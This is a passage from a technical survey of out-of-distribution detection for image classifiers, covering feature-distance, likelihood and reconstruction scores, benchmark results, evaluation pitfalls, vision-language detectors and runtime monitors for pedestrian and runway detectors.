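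Storing 2,048 four-byte features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes, while the class means and covariance for the Mahalanobis score take about 25 megabytes. Sun and colleagues got similar results from a random 1% of the stored vectors, provided that they reduced k in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that searching for neighbours slows down every prediction. The delay was small in tests by Sun and colleagues, where each image took 10.3 milliseconds with the full store and 7.0 with raw confidence. Pasarkar and Dieng's score avoids the search by measuring how much a new vector would increase the diversity of each class's features. Its fast version needs only the main direction of each class's features and how strongly those features align with it.

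Another compromise is to describe the training features with a set of boxes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) divides each class's training examples into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity in each cluster. These ranges form the cluster's box. For a new frame, the method counts how many values fall outside each box belonging to the predicted class and uses the smallest count as the score. A frame that fits inside one of these boxes scores 0. Engineers can adjust the threshold on this score, which a simple inside-or-outside test doesn't allow.

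### When different inputs have the same features

Every score so far uses the classifier's own activations. If two frames produce the same final features, they produce the same logits, softmax values, energy, Mahalanobis distance and neighbours, so no threshold on any of these can separate them. When a network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same features, researchers call it feature collapse. This differs from the neural collapse described earlier, in which the features of training examples from the same class converge.

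Networks lose information because classification requires it. A contributor to the forum discussion *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* explains informally that a network devotes little of its latent space to differences that don't help it choose a label, so unfamiliar inputs may end up "pinched" together. Some information is lost because the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. If a layer computes (3, −2) for one frame and (3, −7) for another, ReLU turns both into (3, 0). Reducing the number of values also loses information. Any single linear map from the crop's 24,576 pixel values to 512 features has at least 24,064 independent directions in which the pixels can change without changing the features.

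This is the most damaging failure for the patio umbrella. A classifier that relies on a tall, dark, narrow shape to recognise pedestrians may give the umbrella the features of a pedestrian. Those features would then produce both the wrong label and a score that marks the umbrella as familiar.

Earlier layers may still distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues compute a Mahalanobis distance at each of several layers and take a weighted sum. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the distance at the final layer alone flagged 54.5% of house-number images as unfamiliar, while the weighted sum flagged 91.5%. They fit the weights by logistic regression on validation examples, so the weights depend on which examples the engineers choose.

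Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, also use several layers, but they look at the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. Suppose they find the ten nearest training examples at each of five layers, and 30 of the 50 have a label other than "pedestrian". They compare that count with the number of neighbours that disagree with the correct label of each withheld example. If only 8 of 1,000 withheld examples have more disagreement, the credibility of "pedestrian" is 0.008. The method predicts the label with the highest credibility. An ambiguous but familiar crop can also have neighbours with mixed labels, so credibility combines familiarity with confidence. An umbrella whose nearest neighbours at every layer are all labelled "pedestrian" would get high credibility for that label.

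Engineers can also train the network to preserve more of the differences between inputs. One technique, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. This can keep inputs apart in networks whose blocks add an adjustment g(x) to their input x. If g changes by at most half as much as x does, two inputs that are 1 unit apart stay at least 0.5 units apart after the block. After ten such blocks, however, the guaranteed separation is only about 0.001 units, and a later layer that reduces the number of features can still merge the inputs. Engineers would also have to retrain the network, which they may be unable to do with a large model from another company.

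### Likelihood from a generative model

The score can also come from a separate generative model, which doesn't use the classifier's features. Engineers train this model on the training images, without labels, to assign them as high a probability density as possible. They then compute the density of each new frame and reject the frame if its density is low. Researchers often report the density p(x) as bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower values mean higher density.

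Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured the failure described earlier, in which Glow gives house numbers a higher density than its own training images. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on house numbers, where fewer bits mean higher density. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical house number has about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. A gate that rejected low densities would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 test images.

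PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, also assigned higher densities to the house numbers, as Glow did. So did variational autoencoders, which add random variation to the compressed code and estimate a likelihood. Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing. The effect lasted throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

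Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to differences in variance between the datasets. Suppose a model treats each pixel as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and this describes the familiar images exactly. If unfamiliar images have the same mean but a variance of only 0.25, their pixels lie closer to the Gaussian's peak. −ln p then averages 1.42 per pixel for familiar images and 1.04 for unfamiliar ones, so the model assigns the unfamiliar images a higher density.

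Fitting the model to the low-variance images instead gives averages of 0.73 for those images and 2.23 for the others, and the test works. Similarly, Glow did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density when it was trained on house numbers.

Testing for typicality is one repair. Another, which Pasarkar and Dieng credit to Ren and colleagues, subtracts a background score. Engineers train a second model on broader data and compute

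ln p_familiar(x) − ln p_background(x)

Both models may give smooth, simple images a high density, and the subtraction removes this shared effect. For example, a house number might take 2.4 bits per dimension under the main model and 2.2 under the background model, while a familiar photograph takes 3.5 and 3.8. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so the main model alone would rank the house number as more familiar. The subtraction ranks the photograph higher, because the main model needs 0.3 fewer bits than the background model for the photograph but 0.2 more for the house number. The background model is a substitute for the unknown distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so the method works only as well as the background model approximates that distribution.

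Engineers apply the same idea to the Mahalanobis score by fitting one Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and subtracting the squared distance to its mean from the smallest squared distance to a class mean. Pasarkar and Dieng found that subtracting a background term doesn't always help, so they made it optional in their own score.

### Reconstruction error

In an autoencoder, the network suggested earlier for the gate, an encoder compresses a frame x into a short code and a decoder turns the code into a rebuilt frame x̂. Engineers train both parts on familiar frames, without labels, to minimise

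error = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values. The error on a new frame is its score, and engineers set the threshold from the errors on withheld familiar frames. The method assumes that the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar frames badly, but nothing in this training requires it to.

Suppose each frame has just two pixel values, and in every training frame the two values are equal and lie between −3 and 3. An autoencoder with a single number as its code can store the average of the two values and use it for both pixels, which rebuilds every training frame perfectly. It rebuilds (1, −1) as (0, 0), with an error of 1, which the gate can detect. But it also rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, although that frame is far outside the training range, because the rule it learned still works there.

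An autoencoder for images may learn to reconstruct edges, smooth surfaces and common shapes, which also make up many unfamiliar scenes. An unfamiliar object, such as a closed umbrella against a grey wall, could therefore be easier to reconstruct than a familiar pedestrian in front of wet leaves.

In the two-pixel example, checking the code as well as the error solves the problem. The training codes all lie between −3 and 3, while the code for (100, 100) is 100. Engineers can apply one of the distance scores to the codes and reject a frame if either its code or its error is unusual. ViM takes a related approach with a classifier's features. According to Pasarkar and Dieng, it finds the directions in which familiar features mainly vary, measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them, and combines the result with the logits.

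Some classes are harder to reconstruct than others, and Pohland and Tomlin adjust for this. They measure the mean and standard deviation of the reconstruction error for each class on withheld data, and use them to convert a new frame's error into an estimated probability that the frame is in distribution. They multiply this probability by the raw confidence, and choose a setting that makes the average product on the withheld data equal the classifier's accuracy there. The withheld data contain no unfamiliar frames, so this adjustment can't measure how often unfamiliar frames have low errors.

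In one test, a classifier trained on common German speed limit signs was given 20 km/h signs, which were not in its training data. The combined score and raw confidence both separated the new signs from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.94, so the reconstruction error added no measurable benefit. This may be because the new signs have the same ring and similar digits, which the autoencoder can already reconstruct.

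Averaging over the whole frame can also hide a small unfamiliar object. In a crop of 128 by 64 pixels, an 8-by-8-pixel object covers less than 1% of the area. If the error there is 20 times the usual level, the average error for the crop rises by only about 15%, which may be within the normal range. Pohland and Tomlin therefore developed a version that hides one region of the image at a time, has a network fill it in from the surroundings, and measures the error in that region alone.

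### Two latent spaces with different blind spots

Engineers can compute distances between inputs in the latent space of the perception model or in that of a separate autoencoder. The perception model's features preserve what helps it choose a label, while the autoencoder's codes preserve what helps it reconstruct the image. Those codes may include the colour of the road surface but omit a small detail that distinguishes a cyclist from a pedestrian. Two frames can therefore be close together in one space and far apart in the other.

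| What the score uses | Unfamiliar frame it may accept | Familiar frame it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| The perception model's features | An umbrella with the features of a pedestrian | A rare pose with few similar training examples |
| A separate autoencoder's reconstruction error | An umbrella that is easy to redraw | A pedestrian against a detailed background |
| A decoder that redraws the frame from the perception model's features | A small object that barely changes the average error | A pedestrian whose clothing the features don't describe |

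Engineers can use the decoder in the last row to detect feature collapse. They freeze the classifier and train only the decoder to rebuild each frame from the classifier's features. If an umbrella and a pedestrian have the same features, the decoder produces the same picture for both, probably of a pedestrian because it was trained on pedestrians. The large error on the umbrella then shows that the classifier discarded information about it. But the classifier also discards harmless details such as the pattern on a coat, so familiar frames will have larger errors too, and engineers will need a higher threshold.

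Pohland and Tomlin choose an arrangement between these two. They give the autoencoder's encoder the same layout as the classifier, so that the reconstruction error will indicate how well the classifier's features represent the frame. However, two networks with the same layout can learn different features if they are trained for different tasks. An encoder that shares only the layout may therefore encode two frames differently when the classifier encodes them alike, or the reverse.

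A separate autoencoder is useful because it may not make the same mistakes as the classifier, but the two aren't fully independent. They usually learn from the same images and receive the same camera signal. If the training set includes umbrellas mislabelled as pedestrians, the classifier may learn the wrong label, and the autoencoder will correctly score umbrellas as familiar. If the camera's resolution is too low to show the difference between two objects, neither network can tell them apart.

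Suppose a feature-based score and an autoencoder each accept 20% of unfamiliar frames, and the gate requires both to accept a frame. The gate then accepts 4% of unfamiliar frames if the two scores' mistakes are independent, and 20% if the mistakes are the same. It may also reject more familiar frames than either score alone, up to 10% if each rejects 5%. Engineers have to run both scores on the same test frames to measure how much their mistakes overlap.

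## How well these scores detect unfamiliar inputs

Researchers compare familiarity scores on shared benchmarks, each with one set of familiar images and several sets of unfamiliar ones. The results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images a benchmark contains and on whether anyone used similar images to tune the score.

### How a detection benchmark works

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image classifiers. In one of its tests, researchers train a classifier on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, set aside 1,000 of the test images for tuning and compute the familiarity score on the other 9,000. They then score images from six other datasets. Two of these, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, form the near group and consist mostly of photographs of objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The other four form the far group and contain handwritten digits,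 house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes because they overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes.

Dividing unfamiliar datasets by content is harder when ImageNet is the familiar data, because its 1,000 classes already cover so much. OpenOOD therefore calls an unfamiliar dataset near if existing detectors do badly on it and far if they do well. The near group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, a smaller set that people checked by hand. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. A large gap between near and far results on ImageNet partly results from this way of grouping the datasets.

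Many scores have settings to tune, so OpenOOD also provides unfamiliar images for tuning them. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the outlier images used for training also appeared in the test. This turned detection into ordinary classification, because the network had already seen examples of the classes it had to detect.

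In the standard test, only new classes count as unfamiliar. A second, "full-spectrum" test adds altered images of familiar classes, such as a blurred dog, which the detector should accept. This is closer to how engineers want a gate to behave. All the methods in the OpenOOD study did much worse on it than on the standard test.

### Results for leading methods

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) ran 11 detectors on the OpenOOD datasets, using 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors, followed by the average FPR@95.

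| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.77 / 73% | 0.85 / 54% | 0.78 / 79% | 0.75 / 84% |
| Energy | 0.72 / 73% | 0.79 / 57% | 0.79 / 78% | 0.77 / 82% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 / 77% | 0.90 / 44% | 0.78 / 79% | 0.80 / 74% |
| ViM | 0.77 / 73% | 0.91 / 38% | 0.75 / 84% | 0.81 / 71% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.80 / 64% | 0.92 / 34% | 0.75 / 82% | 0.81 / 69% |
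| VarRatio | 0.82 / 60% | 0.94 / 29% | 0.77 / 81% | 0.83 / 69% |

VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, compares the smallest Mahalanobis distance to a class with the variance of the distances to all classes. They reimplemented the other methods, and their AUROCs were within 0.015 of the published figures on the one network that OpenOOD also tested. They tuned nearest neighbours and ViM on the test images, which favours those two methods.

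Even the best of these scores accepts 60% of the near images on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, normalising and measuring the Mahalanobis distance works better than raw confidence on the far images but worse on the near ones. Far images can also be harder to detect than near ones. Raw confidence does slightly worse on CIFAR-100's far images than on its near ones, and *AOE* (2026), a study of training with outliers, reports the same order, with AUROCs of 0.78 for far images and 0.80 for near ones. A classifier may confidently label a digit even though, to a person, it looks nothing like a photograph of an apple.

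The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of score. The energy score's average AUROC was 0.53 on one ImageNet classifier and 0.90 on another. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that energy beats raw confidence on the far images, 0.89 against 0.85, on ResNet-50, a common test network. But energy does worse than raw confidence when averaged over Lee and Kang's 11 networks. A team therefore has to test a score on its own model.

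### Unfamiliar images from inside ImageNet

Larger networks do far better on some of these datasets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, an accurate classifier with extensive pretraining. With the best of 21 detectors picked for each dataset, FPR@95 was 5.8% on OpenImage-O and 16.9% on NINCO. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a team deploying a classifier can't choose its detector after seeing the unfamiliar images.

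The same network and detectors did much worse on a new set of images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation data. They started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. One image, originally labelled "electric ray", showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Annotators compared each image with the classes it most resembled, helped by a language model's description and a reverse image search. They found that 655 images clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes and 962 did show an ImageNet class, but they couldn't settle the remaining 980.

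On the 655 images, EVA02-L with its best detector had an FPR@95 of 65.0%. DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion weights, did best of the eight classifiers at 64.4%, and ResNet-50 had 80.2%. With 655 images, chance could shift each figure by about four percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between 65% and 17%.

These images are about as hard to detect as unfamiliar images can be, because human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of a familiar class. They came from the same collection process as the training images, which probably include similar mistakes, so they are in-distribution by the same-source definition. Rozumnyi and colleagues call them out-of-distribution because their classes aren't on the list. For a pedestrian classifier, the closest equivalent may be a shop mannequin that annotators mistook for a person.

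### Distance and doubt are different from origin

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because the scores don't measure whether a frame came from a different distribution. A distance score measures how far the frame's features are from the training features. An output score, such as raw confidence, measures how unsure the model is about which of its labels to choose.

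Li and colleagues demonstrate the first mismatch with a small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of new images of these classes correctly. But its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, since fur or a face was enough to rule out airplanes and trucks.

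Li and colleagues next tested how much information about unfamiliarity the features of larger networks contain. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on features labeled "familiar" or "unfamiliar", then tested it on new images from the same datasets. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples to train on. Even the oracle made many mistakes on difficult datasets. They treat its AUROC as an upper bound for any score based on those features, and call the gap between that AUROC and 1 irreducible error.

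A linear classifier's AUROC isn't strictly an upper bound on how well a score can detect unfamiliar inputs. If a single feature follows N(0,1) for familiar inputs and N(0,100), with a standard deviation of 10, for unfamiliar ones, a linear rule does no better than guessing, but distance from zero has an AUROC of 0.94. With many features, the difference may be small. When Lee and Kang used a small neural network for the same task on ImageNet features, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.989 for a linear fit. The linear classifier's AUROC is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well the features can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't prove that no score could do better.

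Real detectors fall short of the oracle mainly because engineers don't know which features to use. Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others. To choose the right directions, engineers would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

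Output scores have a different weakness, which is that a classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several of its classes at once, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. On photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, the classifiers were about as confident as on ImageNet itself, and every output score did little better than guessing.

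These errors are common in larger tests. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, raw confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and energy and two other output scores also averaged above 60%. Combining a distance score with an output score helped on textures, where the two made different mistakes, but it did not help consistently on other datasets. If a model computes the same features for a dog and a cat, neither score nor their sum can distinguish them.

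A gate that uses a separate generative model can also fail. Li and colleagues used a diffusion model (a model that learns to remove noise from images) trained only on ImageNet. When they added noise to texture photographs it had never seen, the model often restored them accurately, so its error did not indicate whether a texture was familiar. The same model detected iNaturalist images as unfamiliar fairly well.

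### Training on outliers

If a classifier has no reason to learn what unfamiliar inputs look like, engineers can try to give it one. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the network to be unsure about them. The loss for a familiar example and an outlier is

loss = −ln p_correct − (α/K) Σₖ ln qₖ

where p_correct is the probability of the familiar example's label, qₖ is the outlier's probability for class k, K is the number of classes and α sets the strength of the second term. That term is lowest when every qₖ equals 1/K. If the patio umbrella from the earlier example were an outlier in training, its logits of 6, 1 and 0 would give a value of 3.7 before multiplying by α, compared with a minimum of 1.1.

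Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, using images from Tiny ImageNet classes as the outliers. Detection improved on most of the unfamiliar datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy fell on familiar images, and fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to give low confidence to a wide range of inputs, including some it would otherwise have labelled correctly. They tested only one small architecture, so the loss of accuracy may differ for other networks. A car using such a model might detect more unfamiliar objects but misclassify more pedestrians in fog.

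Another option is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The pedestrian classifier's "background" class has the same limitation.

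### What larger models and broader training change

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that an imperfect proxy can still be useful, and that it improves as models learn from more varied data. Their results support much of this. With the largest logit as the score, FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD was 85% for a ResNet-18 trained only on ImageNet and 45% for ViT-G/14, a much larger network pretrained on a vast collection of web images. Across 54 models, more accurate classifiers were generally better detectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many kinds of image is more likely to have features that distinguish a new class from a familiar one.

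This weakens the lesson of the cat and dog experiment. Training on three classes doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes dogs, but a network with broad pretraining has probably learned it, even if its final labels don't include dogs. Kazanskii and Kasianov's neighbour-counting method also worked better with features from a large pretrained network. Engineers with a narrow pedestrian classifier could therefore take their gate's features from a more broadly trained network.

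Part of the improvement may come from overlap between the pretraining and test data. The best of the 54 classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that is also the source of ImageNet-OOD, and their AUROC jumped with almost no change in accuracy. Pretraining on images of umbrellas gives a car's model a real advantage when one appears. But a benchmark made of such objects will overestimate how well the gate detects something that was in neither collection.

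Larger models haven't eliminated the errors, either. With ViT-G/14 features, Li and colleagues' oracle still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did worse. They conclude that scaling can't fix a method designed around the wrong question. The evidence supports the weaker claim that progress on difficult images is slow, and it doesn't show that a gate built on these scores is worthless.

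Such a gate works better on some unfamiliar inputs than on others. In the earlier example, one frame in 1,000 was unfamiliar, and the model failed on half of the unfamiliar frames it received. Without a gate, unfamiliar frames would cause a failure in one frame in 2,000. A gate that accepts 17% of unfamiliar frames, as EVA02-L's best detector did on NINCO, reduces this to about one in 12,000. A gate that accepts 65%, the figure for the images from inside ImageNet, reduces it to about one in 3,000, which prevents about a third of these failures.

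In both cases, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames rejects one in 20. For a camera running at 30 frames per second, that is an average of 1.5 false alarms per second, though they would tend to come in bursts. Engineers would have to accept far more than 95% of familiar frames or combine the results from many frames, and FPR@95 doesn't measure how well a score would work under those conditions.

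### Learning to recognise the test set

Some detectors fit their score using examples of unfamiliar images. Researchers usually test these detectors on other images from the same unfamiliar dataset, so a good result can't come from memorising individual images. Lee and Kang suspected that such a detector can learn to recognise that dataset rather than unfamiliar images in general.

To measure this, they fitted each score twice. In the usual procedure, they fitted it on half of the familiar test images and half of one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on the remaining halves. In the stricter procedure, they tested it on the same images but fitted it on the other unfamiliar datasets, without using any images from the tested one. The table gives the average AUROC under each procedure.

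| What the fit could adjust | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, strict | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit with a weight for every feature appeared to detect unfamiliar inputs very well, with an AUROC of 0.945. On a dataset not used for fitting, its AUROC fell to 0.747, which is worse than VarRatio with no fitting. Its FPR@95 rose from 26% to 80%. On ImageNet, the linear fit still beat VarRatio under the strict procedure, but kept only about a quarter of its apparent gain.

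One reason is that a fit on all the features can learn which familiar classes an unfamiliar dataset lies near. Suppose the features of house numbers tend to lie near those of the class "keyboard". The fit can then learn to treat anything near "keyboard" as unfamiliar. This works on new images of house numbers, but not on textures that lie near other classes, and it also makes real keyboards look unfamiliar.

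Lee and Kang tested this explanation by fitting scores to the list of an image's distances to every class. One version kept the distances in class order, so the fit could learn about a particular class, such as "keyboard". The other sorted the same distances by size, hiding each distance's class. On CIFAR-100, withholding the dataset lowered the AUROC by 0.168 with the original list and by 0.068 with the sorted one. The drop was larger with the original list on all 17 networks.

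They also derived a formula for the loss. For each unfamiliar dataset, take the arrow from the average familiar features to the average unfamiliar ones, measured in standard deviations. If the arrow has length L, and θ is the angle between it and the average arrow for the other datasets, then

separation lost = L × (1 − cos θ)

For an arrow of length 2, the usual procedure gives an AUROC of 0.92. The strict procedure gives 0.90 when the cosine is 0.91, the average for scores that can't identify a class, and 0.72 when the cosine is 0.42, the average for scores that can. The formula assumes a linear score and the same covariance for familiar and unfamiliar features, but it closely matched the measured losses on ImageNet.

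A single adjustable constant did not cause this problem. Lee and Kang tuned one constant, the weight given to the variance of the class distances, on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for tuning. The average AUROC was 0.807 on CIFAR-100 and 0.894 on ImageNet, and both averages were the same when they chose the constant on the other datasets instead. The constant was safe to tune, but it gained almost nothing over VarRatio. Tuning it separately on each test dataset appeared to gain a little more, but about two thirds of that gain on ImageNet and all of it on CIFAR-100 disappeared when they did not tune on the test dataset.

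The warning applies to some well-known results. Lee and Kang point out that Lee and colleagues' 2018 method, a weighted sum of distances from several layers, uses different weights for each unfamiliar dataset. Part of its large advantage on house numbers may therefore not carry over to other images. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) had already proposed a test with three datasets: a familiar one, an unfamiliar one for fitting and a different unfamiliar one for testing. They found that earlier methods had low accuracy on realistic images.

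Lee and Kang's evidence comes from two benchmarks with five or six unfamiliar datasets each. The loss shrank as they added datasets to the fit, and was still shrinking when they had no more to add. A much more varied collection might help a detector recognize unfamiliar inputs more generally. Engineers can test this for their own gate by leaving one whole kind of unfamiliar object, such as umbrellas, out of the fit and measuring how well the gate detects it.

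### Vision-language models

A vision-language model computes features for text as well as images, so it can label a photograph by finding the class name that matches it best. It needs no further training for this, and engineers can also give it a list of names for things outside the familiar classes. The score is then

score = A / (A + B)

where A adds up how strongly the image matches the familiar names and B does the same for the outside names. If the patio umbrella has a total match of 20 with "pedestrian" and "cyclist" and 80 with a list that includes "closed umbrella", its score is 0.2 and the gate can reject it. Without that entry, B might be 5, and the score would be 0.8.

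Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this on their 655 images. For SigLIP2-g, one of the best of eight such models, FPR@95 was 71.8% without outside names. They then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names and lowered FPR@95 to 51.3%. With the correct names of the objects in the 655 images, it fell to 6.0%. No real gate could have that list, but the result shows that the model's features separate most of these images from the familiar classes. The method still requires people to think of the right names first, which is hardest for unexpected objects.

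Results on other datasets vary as widely as they do for ordinary classifiers. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses outside names with CLIP, an older vision-language model, and reports an FPR@95 of 18% on textures and 61% on NINCO. EVA02-L does much better on NINCO, at 16.9%, so handling text doesn't automatically make a model a better detector.

It is often unclear what counts as unfamiliar to these models. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that companies rarely disclose their training data, and that web captions don't sort objects into a fixed list of classes. Nobody can confirm that a mascot costume or a closed umbrella was missing from billions of images. They therefore define an object as OOD if it probably received little attention during training, either because it is incidental to the scene or because it has an unusual form. To find such objects,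 they measured how well each object's name matched its photograph using two models, CLIP and BLIP-2. Objects that matched poorly according to both models went into the hard group.

Lin and colleagues then asked ten vision-language models whether an image contained a given object. Most were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard group than on ordinary objects, including GPT-4o at 26%. In many of the errors, the model missed an object that was there, which would be dangerous on a road. However, the models weren't asked to flag unfamiliar images, so the test doesn't measure how well they detect them.

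The benchmark's definition is also partly circular. It selects objects that two vision-language models match poorly with their names, so other models of the same kind are likely to perform poorly on them too. For models with undisclosed training data, Lin and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the objects are OOD. But a small, half-hidden bicycle at the edge of a street scene could be hard to recognize even if the training data contained millions like it.

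Engineers who use such a model can instead choose their own reference set, such as images from the streets where the car will drive, and measure how closely each new frame resembles it. This score has a clear meaning, but it does not measure how familiar the frame is to the model. A frame unlike anything in the reference set might be common in the model's training data, and the model might handle it well.

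## Using the signals to predict errors and hand over control

For each frame, the system around a perception model either uses the model's answer or hands control to something else. The choice should depend on whether the answer is right, but the system can only estimate that from the model's confidence and its familiarity with the input. Engineers therefore have to measure how well each signal predicts errors and work out how serious a wrong decision would be.

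### Four combinations of input and answer

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the answer can be right or wrong:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A pedestrian in daylight, labelled "pedestrian" | A cyclist blurred by motion at dusk, labelled "pedestrian" |
| Unfamiliar input | A person in a mascot costume, labelled "pedestrian" | A closed patio umbrella, labelled "pedestrian" |

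A gate that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would accept the top row and reject the bottom row. It would therefore accept the wrong label for the cyclist and reject the correct answer about the mascot.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a gate by how well it separates the columns. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

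scope of f = {x : f(x) = correct label of x}

Any other input is out-of-model-scope. Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes, so the ideal gate differs between them too.

Anyone with labelled test data can check whether an input is in scope, but deciding where the training distribution ends takes judgement. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing amounts. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of the images at a brightness factor of 2, and 37.9% at a factor of 4, but nobody can say at which factor the images become out-of-distribution (OOD).

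These accuracies show that a perfect detection score can be misleading. Suppose a gate receives 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, and rejects exactly the brightened ones, for an AUROC of 1. At a brightness factor of 4, it catches 6,210 of the classifier's 6,840 errors. At a factor of 2, it catches 1,960 of 2,590 errors, and 8,040 of its 10,000 rejections discard a correct answer.

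Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset. They concluded that very good results at detecting OOD inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by those results doesn't identify the best one for catching errors. They also found that fitting monitors only to training examples the network had classified correctly, as Cheng and colleagues did with their activation patterns, made the monitors better.

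The distance and softmax scores can also detect errors, using the same formulas. Engineers only have to test how well the scores separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, instead of familiar datasets from unfamiliar ones.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried this on a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small network, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation. Three monitors checked each image in turn:

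- The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant for. In an aircraft, this information would come from sensors such as GPS.
- The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The third looked at the values the detector computes just before its output, and rejected the image if they fell outside the boxes that enclosed the values for correct detections in training.

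Dario and colleagues class the third as an out-of-model-scope monitor. Their category includes every monitor that uses a model's features or outputs, including most published OOD detectors, because an unusual value could come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely enough, which happened in 20.2% of images. The first three columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

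| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Detector's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

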